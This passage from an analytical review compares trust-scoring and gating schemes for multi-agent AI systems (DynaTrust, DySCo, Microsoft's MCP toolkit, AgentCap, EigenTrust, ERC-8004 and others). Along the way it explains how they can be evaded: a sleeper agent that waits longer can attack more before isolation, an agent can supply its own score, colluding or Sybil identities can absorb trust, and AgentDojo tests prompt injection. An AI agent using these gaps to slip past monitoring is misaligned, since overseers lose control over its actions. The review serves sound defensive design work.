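The forgetting factor therefore affects how fast the score moves but not where it settles. Nipu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with γ = 0.985 and ω = 3, and the scores settled within 0.007 of the formula's prediction on average. The simulation used random successes and failures rather than language models, so it confirms the algebra but can't show that real agents behave this way. The formula is slightly off when forgetting is fast, because it divides one average by another. With γ = 0.9, ω = 3 and ρ = 0.9, it gives 0.75, while the true average score is about 0.77.

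With a penalty, the score can no longer be read as the probability of a right answer, because it settles below that probability. When ω is 3, a peer that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and a peer has to be right about 92% of the time to settle at 0.80.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) reaches the same long-run level without forgetting. It scores agents on whether their reports prove valid, and a false report counts k times as much as a valid one. If a share p of an agent's reports is false, the score approaches (1 − p)/(1 + (k − 1)p), which is the formula above with ρ = 1 − p and ω = k. In another version, the penalty escalates as false reports accumulate, so any constant error rate above zero drives an agent's score toward zero over time. This deters agents from mixing lies with honest reports, but agents that make occasional honest mistakes also end up with scores near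 zero.

### Five failures and fifteen successes

With γ = 0.9 and ω = 3, a peer that has been right 90% of the time has settled counts of a = 9 and b = 3. Suppose it then fails five times in a row, perhaps because of a bad update, and afterwards answers every request correctly.

| Stage | Good evidence (a) | Bad evidence (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 failure | 8.10 | 5.70 | 0.59 |
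| 2 failures | 7.29 | 8.13 | 0.47 |
| 3 failures | 6.56 | 10.32 | 0.39 |
| 4 failures | 5.90 | 12.29 | 0.32 |
| 5 failures | 5.31 | 14.06 | 0.27 |
| then 5 successes | 7.23 | 8.30 | 0.47 |
| 10 successes | 8.37 | 4.90 | 0.63 |
| 14 successes | 8.93 | 3.22 | 0.74 |
| 15 successes | 9.04 | 2.89 | 0.76 |

The peer needs fifteen straight successes to make up for five failures. It would usually need more than fifteen look-ups to get them, because a peer that is right 90% of the time has only about a 21% chance of giving fifteen right answers in a row. It also needs clients to keep sending it work while its score is low.

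The first failure lowers the score by 0.16 points, and the fifth lowers it by only 0.05. The score therefore falls most when the client has the least reason to think that a failure was more than an ordinary mistake.

### Can one malicious act collapse trust?

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, describe a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off an attack. Auditors label each instruction that an agent sends as safe or unsafe. In the notation used above, the counts then change as follows:

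- After a safe act, a becomes a + c.
- After an unsafe act, b becomes b + cΨ.

The score is again a/(a + b). The factor c is at least 1 and rises for critical tasks such as writing code. Ψ is the penalty for unsafe acts. Li and colleagues claim that a single malicious act identified with high confidence can trigger a "rapid trust collapse".

The printed rule has no forgetting factor, so the claim is hard to sustain for an agent with a long record. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, so suppose its counts start at a = 1 and b = 0, with c = 1 and an assumed penalty of 10. After 100 safe acts, one unsafe act lowers the score to 101/111, or 0.91. The system isolates an agent when its score falls below a threshold, and Li and colleagues give 0.3 as an example. The agent would need 24 unsafe acts in total to fall below 0.3.

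A single act brings the score below 0.3 only if its penalty exceeds 7/3 times the good evidence. A penalty of 10 is enough only if the agent has three or fewer safe acts behind it. After 100 safe acts, the penalty would have to be about 236. So under this rule, a sleeper agent that waits longer can commit more attacks before the system isolates it.

Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1. They list α = 0.95 and β = 0.25, the symbols they use for the good and bad counts, but don't connect these values to the penalty. The penalty can't be worked out from their case study either. In it, a coding agent mixes attacks with normal work, and its score falls below 0.3 at turn 69, to 0.226. At least one of the run's 20 attacks comes after the agent is replaced, so the agent had completed at least 50 safe turns by turn 69.

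If the starting counts are the same and c is constant, the score can fall from 0.3 or more to 0.226 in one step only if the penalty is at least 55. A penalty that large would have cut the score to about 0.11 after the attack at turn 7, and the system would have isolated the agent at that point. Either c changed during the run, the starting counts were much larger, or the software used a different rule from the printed one. The replacement agent's score also suggests that the run differed from the printed rule in some way, because the score was about 0.95 after a few harmless turns, while the printed rule would have kept it at its starting value of 1.0.

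Adding forgetting would make the claim achievable. With γ = 0.9, the good count can't exceed 10 however long the agent behaves well, so one failure with a penalty just above 21 would lower the agent's score below 0.3 even after the longest perfect record.

### Newcomers and idle peers

DynaTrust starts every agent at full trust, while the Beta reputation system starts it at 0.5. SGTO-MAS starts it at zero by multiplying the trust score by a correction for newcomers:

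T̃ = T × (1 − e^(−n/ς))

T̃ is the corrected score, n is the number of interactions so far, and ς is a constant that sets how many interactions the agent needs before its score counts almost in full. With ς = 10, an agent with a raw score of 0.90 has a corrected score of 0.35 after five interactions, 0.57 after ten and 0.86 after thirty.

The correction prevents an agent from earning much trust through a lucky start, but it treats an unknown agent like one known to be bad. A client that requires a minimum score might never send a newcomer the work it needs to raise n. The correction also depends on the total number of interactions, not on how recent they are. An agent that completed 50 jobs two years ago, while running a different model, still gets almost full credit for them.

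The rules also differ in what happens to a peer that nobody uses for a while:

| Rule | High score after a long idle period | Low score after a long idle period |
|---|---|---|
| Decay by the clock | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Moving average, updated only by observations | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Beta, with fading counts and a fixed prior | Falls towards 0.5 | Rises towards 0.5 |
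| Beta, with both parameters fading equally | Stays the same, with less evidence behind it | Stays the same, with less evidence behind it |

Before any look-ups, the Beta reputation system gives each peer one unit of good evidence and one unit of bad evidence, called the prior. If the prior doesn't fade but the client keeps discounting the observed evidence while a peer is idle, a peer with a poor record can improve its score by waiting. A fixed prior also keeps scores away from the extremes. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, scores always stay between 1/12 and 11/12, which is consistent with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and at most one unit of new evidence per negotiation.

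*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks both Beta parameters by the same factor over time. An inactive agent keeps its score, but new evidence changes it more. For example, parameters of 45 and 5 give a score of 0.90, and one failure lowers it to 0.88. Once the parameters have shrunk to 9 and 1, the score is still 0.90, but one failure lowers it to 0.82. This seems the most sensible way to treat a returning peer, because inactivity alone isn't evidence of good or bad work.

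### What each setting trades away

The forgetting factor and the penalty most affect how a Beta score behaves. The figures below start from the settled counts of a peer that has been right 90% of the time.

| γ | ω | Settled score | After one failure | Failures in a row to fall below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.299 | 1 |
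| 0.985 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 32 |
| 0.985 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 7 |

A higher γ gives a steadier score because the score is based on more look-ups. The total weight of past observations approaches 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 67 for γ = 0.985. However, a higher γ also makes the score respond more slowly. If the peer turns harmful, the client may accept 32 bad answers instead of five before the score falls below 0.3.

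A higher ω exposes a harmful peer sooner but also penalizes an honest peer more for its mistakes. With γ = 0.9 and ω = 10, one failure is enough to bring the score below 0.3, and this peer normally fails once in every ten look-ups. A client that stopped using peers below 0.3 would soon drop this one, even though its failure rate hadn't changed. Changing the threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because one failure isn't enough evidence to determine whether the peer has changed.

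A larger ς protects the client against a newcomer's short run of good luck, but it shuts out good newcomers for longer. With a high starting score, new peers can find work at once, and so can a peer that ruined its score and returned under a new name.

Wang and colleagues object to setting the discount factor by hand, since the right value depends on how often peers change, which the client usually doesn't know. They treat the peer's past record as a forecast and compare it with the latest outcomes. The less accurate the forecast was, the more weight recent outcomes get in the next score. They report accurate estimates in simulations and on data from Amazon Marketplace. But their method assumes that a peer doesn't adjust its behaviour to the rewards on offer, and the cheating peer does when it saves its false fares for group bookings.

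## What does a protocol do with the score?

A trust score has no effect until some software acts on it. When a fare peer's score falls, the travel agent could just give that peer's next quote less weight. At the other extreme, the issuer of the peer's credentials could cancel them, which would shut the peer out of every system that accepts them. The table lists the main responses from mild to severe.

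| Response | Where it attaches | Cost if the score is too high | Cost if the score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the peer's messages | The client's own prompt or vote, after an A2A message arrives | A false answer counts for too much | A right answer counts for too little |
| Choose which peers may speak | The client's decision to send an A2A message | Bad advice fills one of a few places | Nobody hears a correction |
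| Route tasks | The client's choice of Agent Card | A bad peer does the work | A good peer gets no work and no chance to recover |
| Grant or withdraw tools | A check on each MCP tool call | The peer can alter files or move money | A legitimate job stops halfway |
| Revoke credentials | The service that issues them, outside both protocols | An attacker keeps its access everywhere | An honest peer loses all its clients at once |

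A client can choose any of the first three by itself, and a tool's owner can choose the fourth. Revocation also binds parties that never saw the evidence, so it needs somebody whose decisions they all accept.

### Choosing neighbours and weighting votes

*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) combines the two mildest responses in a system called DySCo. Several agents answer the same question, criticise one another's answers for up to three rounds and then vote. In an ordinary debate every agent reads all the others, so six agents send 30 messages a round. DySCo lets each agent read only two others, which cuts this to 12.

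To pick those two, DySCo gives each possible sender a value:

s = αT + βc + γD + δH − ηL

T is the sender's trust score and c is its stated confidence. D measures how far its answer differs from the receiver's, H measures how relevant its role is to the task, and L is the number of tokens its message will use. The Greek letters are adjustable weights. Disagreement counts in the sender's favour because a trusted peer that gives the same answer adds little.

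Each chosen sender writes up to 120 words, and the receiver sees the sender's trust score next to the message. Gou and Liu say that receivers must treat the opinions of low-trust agents only as counterexamples awaiting verification. A distrusted peer can therefore still point out a mistake, but the receiver shouldn't accept its claim without checking it. This rule depends on a language model following instructions, but the prompt that Gou and Liu print omits the rule. In that prompt, they only ask the receiver to give more consideration to agents with higher trust.

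The final vote weights each agent's answer by its trust multiplied by its confidence, so an overconfident agent can gain influence. The vote of an agent with trust of 0.5 and confidence of 0.99 counts slightly more than that of an agent with trust of 0.8 and confidence of 0.6. The trust update also rewards agreement with the majority, so an agent that is right when the others are wrong can lose trust.

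Gou and Liu tested DySCo on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks, using six agents that all ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads every other | 82.0% | 14,800 |
| Two neighbours at random | 80.5% | 4,200 |
| Two neighbours by past trust alone | 81.8% | 4,200 |
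| DySCo | 84.3% | 4,500 |

DySCo also took about half as long as the full debate, averaging 9.8 seconds against 18.6 across the benchmarks. Most of the reduction comes from sending fewer and shorter messages, since choosing neighbours at random is just as fast. Trust alone added 1.3 points of accuracy over random choice, about the same as the variation between runs. It seems to help more when combined with the other terms, because removing trust from the full system lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and removing disagreement lowered it by 2.2.

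The test gave trust scores little to detect. All six agents ran the same model, so lasting differences in reliability were probably small, and none of them tried to mislead the others. Gou and Liu warn that agents that happen to be right in early rounds may keep getting chosen while the rest stop contributing. They suggest sometimes picking a neighbour at random, which would also give an unlucky peer a chance to be chosen again.

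### Matching the threshold to the risk

In a debate, other agents may catch a bad answer, but when the travel agent sends a look-up to a single peer, it may have no other answer to compare. Budzyn and colleagues therefore have an orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, assess each task's risk and set a threshold score for it. A peer qualifies if its score reaches the threshold and it supplies any cryptographic proof the task requires. Peers with lower scores can still do low-risk work.

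The fare example shows one way to turn a risk into a number, a step Budzyn and colleagues don't explain. Suppose the travel agent will accept an expected loss of $2 per look-up. A wrong fare costs $10 on a single ticket, so the peer must be right at least 80% of the time. A wrong fare on a group booking costs $500, so the requirement rises to 99.6%. Under the basic Beta rule, a newcomer with no failures reaches 0.80 after three right answers but needs 248 to reach 0.996. Those 248 answers should come from group bookings, since the cheating peer could reach the same score by answering correctly only on single tickets.

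The threshold also has to suit the formula. If failures count three times as much as successes, a peer that is right 80% of the time settles at a score of 0.57. A client that set its threshold at 0.80 to accept such peers would exclude them.

A2A needs no new feature for this kind of routing, because the client already decides which peer receives a task. An organisation can also make this decision for all its agents. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, describes a gateway or registry that shows clients only approved Agent Cards, so the organisation could leave out any peer below the threshold. Servers can score their clients too. Google Cloud lists "rejected" among the states that end a task, which gives a fare agent a standard way to refuse work from a client it distrusts.

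### Per-tool thresholds in Microsoft's toolkit

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server withdraws a tool from a distrusted agent by refusing the agent's calls to that tool. It can't leave the tool off the list for that agent's connection, because the protocol has removed sessions and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections (Model Context Protocol, July 2026 change log).

The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) permission system doesn't use trust scores. Authorisation is optional, and servers that use it check an access token whose scopes list what the holder may do. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database with a token the user granted three hours earlier. The request goes through because the token is valid and has the right scope. The token wouldn't show whether the agent's trust score had collapsed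 in those three hours.

Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers*, a guide to its Agent Governance Toolkit, puts a proxy in front of the MCP server to fill this gap. Scores run from 0 to 1,000, and the owner sets a minimum for each tool. The guide's examples are:

| Tool | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Any tool without its own setting | 300 |
| Write files | 800 |
| Deploy software | 900 |
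| Run shell commands | Blocked at any score |

For each call, the proxy makes six checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The caller has supplied an identity.
2. That identity isn't on a block list.
3. The owner hasn't blocked the tool.
4. The score reaches the tool's minimum.
5. The agent holds the required capabilities, such as permission to write to the file system.
6. The agent hasn't exceeded its rate limit.

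A separate trust server keeps the scores. It starts each new agent at 500, adds 10 points for a success, and subtracts 20 for a failure or 10 for a time-out. A new agent can use ordinary tools immediately but needs 30 straight successes before it can write files.

Adding and subtracting fixed amounts has a serious drawback when each change applies to the overall score, because any agent that succeeds more than two-thirds of the time will tend to drift towards the top. The hallucinating peer, which is right 70% of the time, gains an average of one point per look-up (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). After about 300 look-ups it would reach 800 and could write files. Under a Beta rule that counts each failure three times as heavily as a success, the same peer would settle at 0.44 however long it worked.

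The proxy also gets the agent's identity and score from the program that calls it. Microsoft designed the layers so that a builder can install one without the others. If the builder lets an agent's own software supply the score, the agent can give itself 1,000.

### When a refusal lowers the score

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, built a similar gate for MCP with a graded response. An agent must request permission for every tool call, and the trust score is one of seven conditions for getting it. When the score falls below a first threshold, the agent loses its sensitive tools. Below a second, it loses all of them and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment. The score changes as follows:

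- After a normal outcome, t becomes t + 0.01(1 − t).
- After an anomaly, t becomes 0.7t.

An agent starts with a trust score of 0.80, and three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second anomaly and enters the sandbox after the third.

Under these rules, one false alarm can lead to long restrictions on an agent that has done nothing wrong. In Suresh and Gao's example policy for a bank, sending money requires a score of 0.80. One false anomaly lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and it then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to return to 0.80. A refusal by the gate also counts as an anomaly, so if the agent tries twice more to send the money, the two refusals lower its score to 0.27 and put it in the sandbox.

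Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings. In every trial, the protocol sandboxed the agent after one to ten anomalies, and the gate approved the legitimate request. Because each trial included only one legitimate request, the results can't show how often an honest agent would lose its tools over weeks of work.

They also tested the whole gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the text an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time without the gate and never with it. But when there was no attack, the gate reduced the share of tasks completed by 7.2 percentage points. The gate also checks where sensitive values such as a payment recipient come from, and no experiment measures how much the trust score contributes on its own.

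### Trust-Gated Capability Control

The gates above compare a single score with a threshold, but a peer can earn a good overall score by being prompt and cooperative while its statements become unreliable. Nipu and colleagues designed Trust-Gated Capability Control to take high-risk tools away from such an agent. They start from the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox, an earlier finding that more trust between agents improves their results but also exposes them to more harm.

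Their system scores each agent on five layers of trust, from lowest to highest:

1. Epistemic: are its statements reliable?
2. Behavioural: does it act as it should?
3. Role: does it keep to its assigned job?
4. Social: is it accountable to other agents?
5. Institutional: does it follow the system's rules?

Each layer has its own Beta score. A weakness in a lower layer then reduces the scores above it:

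T̃ₗ = Tₗ × Π(1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ))

Tₗ is the score of layer l, and T̃ₗ is its effective score after the reduction. The symbol Π means multiplying together the terms for every lower layer k. The coupling Cₗₖ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much layer l depends on layer k. If an agent scores 0.82 for behaviour but 0.13 on the epistemic layer, a coupling of 1 gives it an effective behavioural score of 0.82 × 0.13, or 0.11. With a coupling of 0.5 the score is 0.46, and with no coupling it stays at 0.82.

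The power mean then combines the five effective scores:

Φ = (Σ αₗT̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p)

Φ is the composite score, the weights αₗ add up to 1, and p is negative. A controller grants a tool only if both of these conditions hold:

- Φ is at least the tool's threshold.
- The effective score of every layer the tool requires is at least that layer's own threshold.

The controller repeats the test at every step and withdraws the tool as soon as either condition fails. If any layer's score gets too low, the controller can also start a repair, such as making the agent check its claims against an outside source.

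### Does the theorem guarantee anything?

Nipu and colleagues prove that an agent with a failed lower layer loses its high-risk tools however well it behaves. If the failed layer's score is at most δ, then

Φ ≤ κδ, where κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p)

The agent therefore loses every tool whose threshold is above κδ. The proof relies on p being negative. A low score raised to the power p is large, so the failed layer's term alone sets a minimum for the sum. Raising the sum to the negative power 1/p turns that minimum into a maximum for Φ. The proof doesn't use the coupling, so the bound would be the same if the layers were independent.

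How much the bound guarantees depends on p and the weights. These are its values when the failed layer scores 0.1:

| p | Smallest weight | κ | Bound on Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 50 | 5.00 |
| −6 | 0.2 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| −6 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 0.19 |

With p = −1 and equal weights of 0.2, the agent is certain to lose only the tools with thresholds above 0.50. If the smallest weight is 0.02, the upper bound on Φ is 5, which is useless because Φ can never exceed 1. With p = −6, the bound is useful in both cases.

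A small weight is most harmful when it belongs to the failed layer. Suppose p = −1, the epistemic layer scores 0.1 with a weight of 0.02, the other layers score 0.9, and there is no coupling. The composite is then 0.78, high enough for many tools. The system's shifting weights would correct this only after someone traced the harm to the epistemic layer.

In such a case the protocol has to rely on the separate layer thresholds. If a tool requires an epistemic score of at least 0.5, an agent with 0.1 can't use it, whatever the weights are. This protection is simple and doesn't need the theorem, but whoever sets up the tool has to list the epistemic layer as a requirement. The protection also needs a check that detects false statements, or the epistemic score will never fall.

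### Revocation in three steps

The evidence for Trust-Gated Capability Control comes from the same numerical study that checked the Beta formula. The study simulates one agent without a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passes about 90% of its checks in every layer. Its epistemic reliability then drops to 30% while its behavioural reliability stays at 93%, like a peer that starts to hallucinate but remains cooperative.

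Nipu and colleagues set p at −6 and the tool's threshold at 0.55. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew the tool an average of 3.1 steps after the drop, with a median of two. A gate based only on behaviour would have left the tool in place. They also drew 20,000 random sets of scores and weights, and the composite always lay between the weakest layer's score and the ordinary weighted average, as is mathematically guaranteed.

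Such fast revocation suggests that the composite was close to the threshold before anything went wrong. An honest agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75 in each layer. Nipu and colleagues don't give the coupling values, but if all the higher layers depend fully on the epistemic layer and nothing else, the agent's effective score is 0.75 in the epistemic layer and 0.56 in the others. With equal weights, its composite is then 0.58.

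Two epistemic failures in a row would bring that composite below 0.55. An honest agent with a 10% error rate has two failures in a row about once every 110 checks, so it would repeatedly lose the tool. With no coupling, its composite would be 0.75, well above 0.55, but the controller would take roughly 28 steps to withdraw the tool after the drop in reliability. The study shows how fast the system catches a bad agent but doesn't report how often it wrongly withdraws a tool from a good one.

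### Revoking credentials

Revoking an agent's credentials can stop all of its work, not just the work that needs a particular tool. In the design by Budzyn and colleagues, a blockchain registry records the trust scores. If an agent's score falls below a global minimum, a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) automatically revokes its credentials. Agents need valid credentials to open a connection, so revocation effectively removes the agent from the network.

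Revocation takes effect only after the blockchain confirms it, and the agent might open a new connection before then. Other agents also have to check the registry whenever they connect, because the revoked agent may still hold an unexpired certificate.

The blockchain makes the record hard to alter, but the score can still be wrong. A dedicated service computes the scores, so one error by that service could cut an honest agent off from every client. Budzyn and colleagues don't describe how such an agent could regain access, and they haven't tested the revocation rule.

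*Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that tests whether agents' skills match their descriptions and records the results on a blockchain run jointly by a group of organisations. Most of the extra cost came from the models that did the testing, which suggests that the blockchain itself would be affordable. The verdicts were all correct on 50 AI models, ten of them adversarial, but only 84% accurate on 1,478 features of real skills from ClawHub, a public collection. At that error rate, automatic revocation would penalise many honest suppliers.

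A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leave it to the builder to connect scores with credentials. In MCP, an authorisation server issues tokens, but the specification doesn't cover how that server works. Google's 2025 A2A specification requires servers to authenticate every request. A server that also checks for revocation each time can refuse a peer's next request after revocation, but one that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept the peer until the token expires. Short-lived tokens limit this delay. In Suresh and Gao's bank policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers a single transfer.

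## How can scores be shared without a central authority?

Revoking a bad peer's credentials protects every client, but it gives whoever calculates the trust score much of the power of a central authority. Several systems described as decentralised rely on a single party to calculate the score.

### Who keeps the score?

Budzyn and colleagues record trust scores on a blockchain, but a single service calculates them. MolTrust, a system that gives agents verifiable identities, is similar. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes how both parties to an interaction sign a record of it, which MolTrust anchors on a public blockchain. Anyone can check the signatures, but a registry run by one organisation calculates each agent's trust score from the records. Kroehl, who works for MolTrust, acknowledges that the registry is centralised for now.

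*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a marketplace for software work that calculates reputation in a "services layer" and keeps the proofs on a blockchain, because the operator of an ordinary signed log could quietly delete entries. However, the paper doesn't specify who would run the services layer, and its operator could still give some entries too little weight.

A blockchain can also record the exchanges themselves. In the protocol from *Decentralized Multi-Agent System with Trust-Aware Communication* (Ding, Twabi and colleagues, 2025), the client posts a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text) of its request. The other agent posts a hash of its encrypted reply, and the client receives the decryption key once it has met conditions such as payment. These hashes could prove that a fare peer quoted $412, but not that the true fare was $389.

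Avoiding a single scorekeeper means changing who does the calculation:

| Arrangement | Who calculates the score | What a client still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private scores | Each client, for its own use | Its own observations |
| Peer reports combined by an algorithm | The peers together | The reports, and any agents the algorithm favours |
| Reports on a public ledger | Anyone who reads them | The reviewers it chooses to count |
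| Recomputable score | Anyone, with the same result | The records that go into the formula |

Private scores are the simplest option, and nobody can corrupt them with false reports. But every client has to discover a bad peer for itself. In the earlier Beta example, a client accepted five bad answers before the peer's score fell below 0.3. If 100 clients used that peer, they would accept 500 bad answers in total. A shared warning could cut this to about five, but a false warning could make all 100 clients stop using an honest peer.

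### EigenTrust with three agents

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed EigenTrust in 2003 to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. It combines the peers' opinions of one another and gives more weight to the opinions of trusted peers. It works as follows:

1. Each agent subtracts failures from successes for every peer it has dealt with, and replaces negative results with zero.
2. It divides each result by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1.
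3. All agents start with equal shares of global trust. In each round, every agent passes its share to its peers in the proportions from step 2.
4. The rounds continue until the shares stop changing.

Suppose agent A splits its trust equally between B and C, B trusts only A, and C splits its trust equally between A and B. The shares then change as follows:

new A = B + ½C

new B = ½A + ½C

new C = ½A

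| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Settled | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A ends up with the most trust because it receives all of B's. B and C each receive half of A's trust, but B also receives half of C's.

These numbers are shares of a fixed total, so A's 0.44 doesn't mean A is right 44% of the time. If more agents joined, the average share would fall even if nobody's work got worse. A client can use the shares to rank peers but can't compare them with a threshold such as 0.80. Dividing by the total also hides how much evidence there is, since B gives A its full trust whether the two have dealt with each other once or a thousand times. Negative results become zero, so a known cheat gets the same score as a stranger.

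Two agents that praise only each other can also absorb everyone else's trust. Suppose C introduces a new agent, D, and the two report trusting only each other. A still passes half its share to C in each round, and C and D pass none back, so they eventually hold all the trust in the system.

EigenTrust addresses this by giving a fixed share of the total trust to a list of pre-trusted agents in every round. If A is the only agent on the list and receives a fifth of the total this way, C and D still end up with 59% of the trust. If A receives half, they end up with 29%. A larger share gives more protection but makes the result depend more on the list, which someone has to write.

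Peers can calculate the scores without a central computer. In the full design, several other peers calculate each peer's score, so that no peer reports its own. A majority vote settles any disagreement.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 publishes the reports and leaves the scoring to whoever reads them. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it in August 2025 as a trust layer for A2A. It consists of three registries, which are smart contracts that store public records:

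- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a description with the agent's network addresses.
- The reputation registry holds clients' feedback.
- The validation registry holds requests for an independent check of a piece of work, along with the results.

In the first version of ERC-8004, the blockchain recorded only that a client had permission to rate an agent, and the client published the rating elsewhere. A later version on Ethereum's site put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required a permission signed by the rated agent. An agent could have given such permissions to friendly reviewers. The live version has dropped these permissions, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. Any account can now rate any agent except one that it owns or operates. This lets critics rate an agent without its consent,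 but it also lets fake customers do so.

The registry deliberately has no official score. Singh explains that participants in early discussions feared a single number would encourage gaming and give one scorer a monopoly. Each reader therefore decides which feedback to count. An explorer from Quicknode (2026), for example, leaves out withdrawn feedback, values outside the range from 0 to 100, and entries whose main label doesn't suggest a score. The label matters because clients can also post measurements such as response times, and 85 milliseconds would otherwise look like a good rating.

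An agent's score can depend heavily on which reviewers are counted. Suppose ten known clients give a fare agent an average of 60, and 90 throwaway accounts give it 100. The overall average is then 96. The specification warns that unfiltered summaries are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many identities.

Singh recommends counting only reviews that come from known clients or include proof of payment. A receipt shows that the agent was paid, but its owner could have paid it from another account and got most of the money back. Reviews from known clients are better evidence, though a newcomer may not know any clients. Newcomers can't yet rely much on agents vouching for one another either, because *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that feedback between agents was rare.

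The validation registry could provide stronger evidence. A validator might rerun the work, with a deposit that it loses if it reports the result dishonestly, or it might check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output. It then posts a result from 0 to 100. But in the specification, the agent's owner requests the check and names the validator, so a client also has to decide whether to trust that validator.

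ERC-8004 is still a draft. Singh reports that, as of September 2026, the identity and reputation registries had been running on Ethereum since January and were available on more than twenty networks. The developers had withdrawn the validation registry for more work. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, along with the agent's reputation.

### What can outsiders recompute?

Kroehl's Combined Evidence Protocol aims to let anyone use public data to check whether a marketplace follows its own rules, such as admitting only agents with a trust score of at least 60. Nobody would then have to rely on the word of the marketplace or an auditor.

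The protocol tests five conditions on the relying parties, the operators that depend on the marketplace's rules:

- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds became public.
- At least N relying parties have passed a check against fake identities.
- They belong to at least K independent clusters.
- No single party has more than a share X of the voting weight.
- No single cluster has more than a share Y of the total.

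The protocol infers clusters from who endorses whom, not from what the parties declare. All five conditions must hold. If N is 50, K is 5 and Y is 30%, a marketplace with 60 relying parties in six clusters has enough parties and clusters. But it fails if 25 of the parties belong to one cluster, because that cluster has 42% of the total, which is over the 30% limit. An attacker would therefore have to create fake parties that look unrelated and keep them looking that way during the waiting period.

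These conditions measure how widely and independently operators have adopted the rules, not whether an individual agent's score is correct. If MolTrust's registry gave a fare agent 55 when its record warranted 65, the marketplace would reject the agent, and all five conditions could still hold.

A recomputable trust score would need a published formula and published records. Anyone could then apply the formula to the records and catch a registry that published a different score. The records have to be readable, because a hash on a blockchain can confirm that a record is unchanged but not reveal what is in it. They also have to be complete, and a peer might refuse to sign a record of its own failure. Requiring both parties to sign each record stops one party from inventing an interaction alone, but the two can still invent one together.

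### Independent scanners in NBTP

A client could avoid both the central registry and the public ledger if somebody independent measured each agent and the client did its own scoring. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes this arrangement:

1. The agent sends a sample of its text to a scanner, which somebody other than the agent's operator must run. It attaches the answer to a small computing puzzle, which makes requests in bulk expensive.
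2. The scanner rates the text from 0 to 1 for "coherence drift", "hallucination density" and "alignment friction", where 0 means no deviation.
3. The scanner signs the ratings. This signed statement is an attestation, and the agent broadcasts it.
4. Each recipient checks the signatures against its stored list of scanner keys and updates its own score for the agent.

The recipient begins by reducing the old score for the time that has passed, using the same exponential decay as Huang and colleagues. It then takes the worst of the three ratings, M. With the default settings, the rest of the update is:

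- If M is 0.3 or more, multiply the score by 1 − 0.4M and set N to 0.
- If M is below 0.3, add 1 to N.
- Add 0.05w(1 − e^(−N/10)) to the score, up to a maximum of 1.

N is the number of clean scans in a row, and w is the weight of the attestation. The worst possible rating cuts a score of 0.90 to 0.54, and the first clean scan afterwards adds less than 0.005. Pelto thus makes trust slow to regain. The score also determines which of four states the agent is in:

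| State | Score | How an agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Probationary | At most 0.50, or 0.65 with a verified human behind it | It passes an entry challenge |
| Trusted | 0.70 or more | It completes at least two hours of probation, three further challenges, and scans by three scanners |
| Suspect | 0.40 to 0.70 | It gets bad ratings, misses scans, or sends no sign of life for five minutes |
| Quarantined | Below 0.40 | Its score falls further, and it must pass the entry challenge again |

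The default rules for newcomers contradict each other. An agent on probation can't score above 0.65 but needs 0.70 to leave probation, so under the rules as written, no newcomer could become trusted. Pelto presumably meant the cap to lift once the agent had met the other requirements, but the draft has no such step.

Scores also fade fast. At the default rate of 0.001 per second, an agent's score falls from 0.90 to below 0.70 after about four minutes without a scan and below 0.40 after less than 14, even without the extra penalties for missed scans. At the slowest permitted rate, these drops take ten times as long. A fare agent with few customers would have to keep paying for scans to stay out of quarantine.

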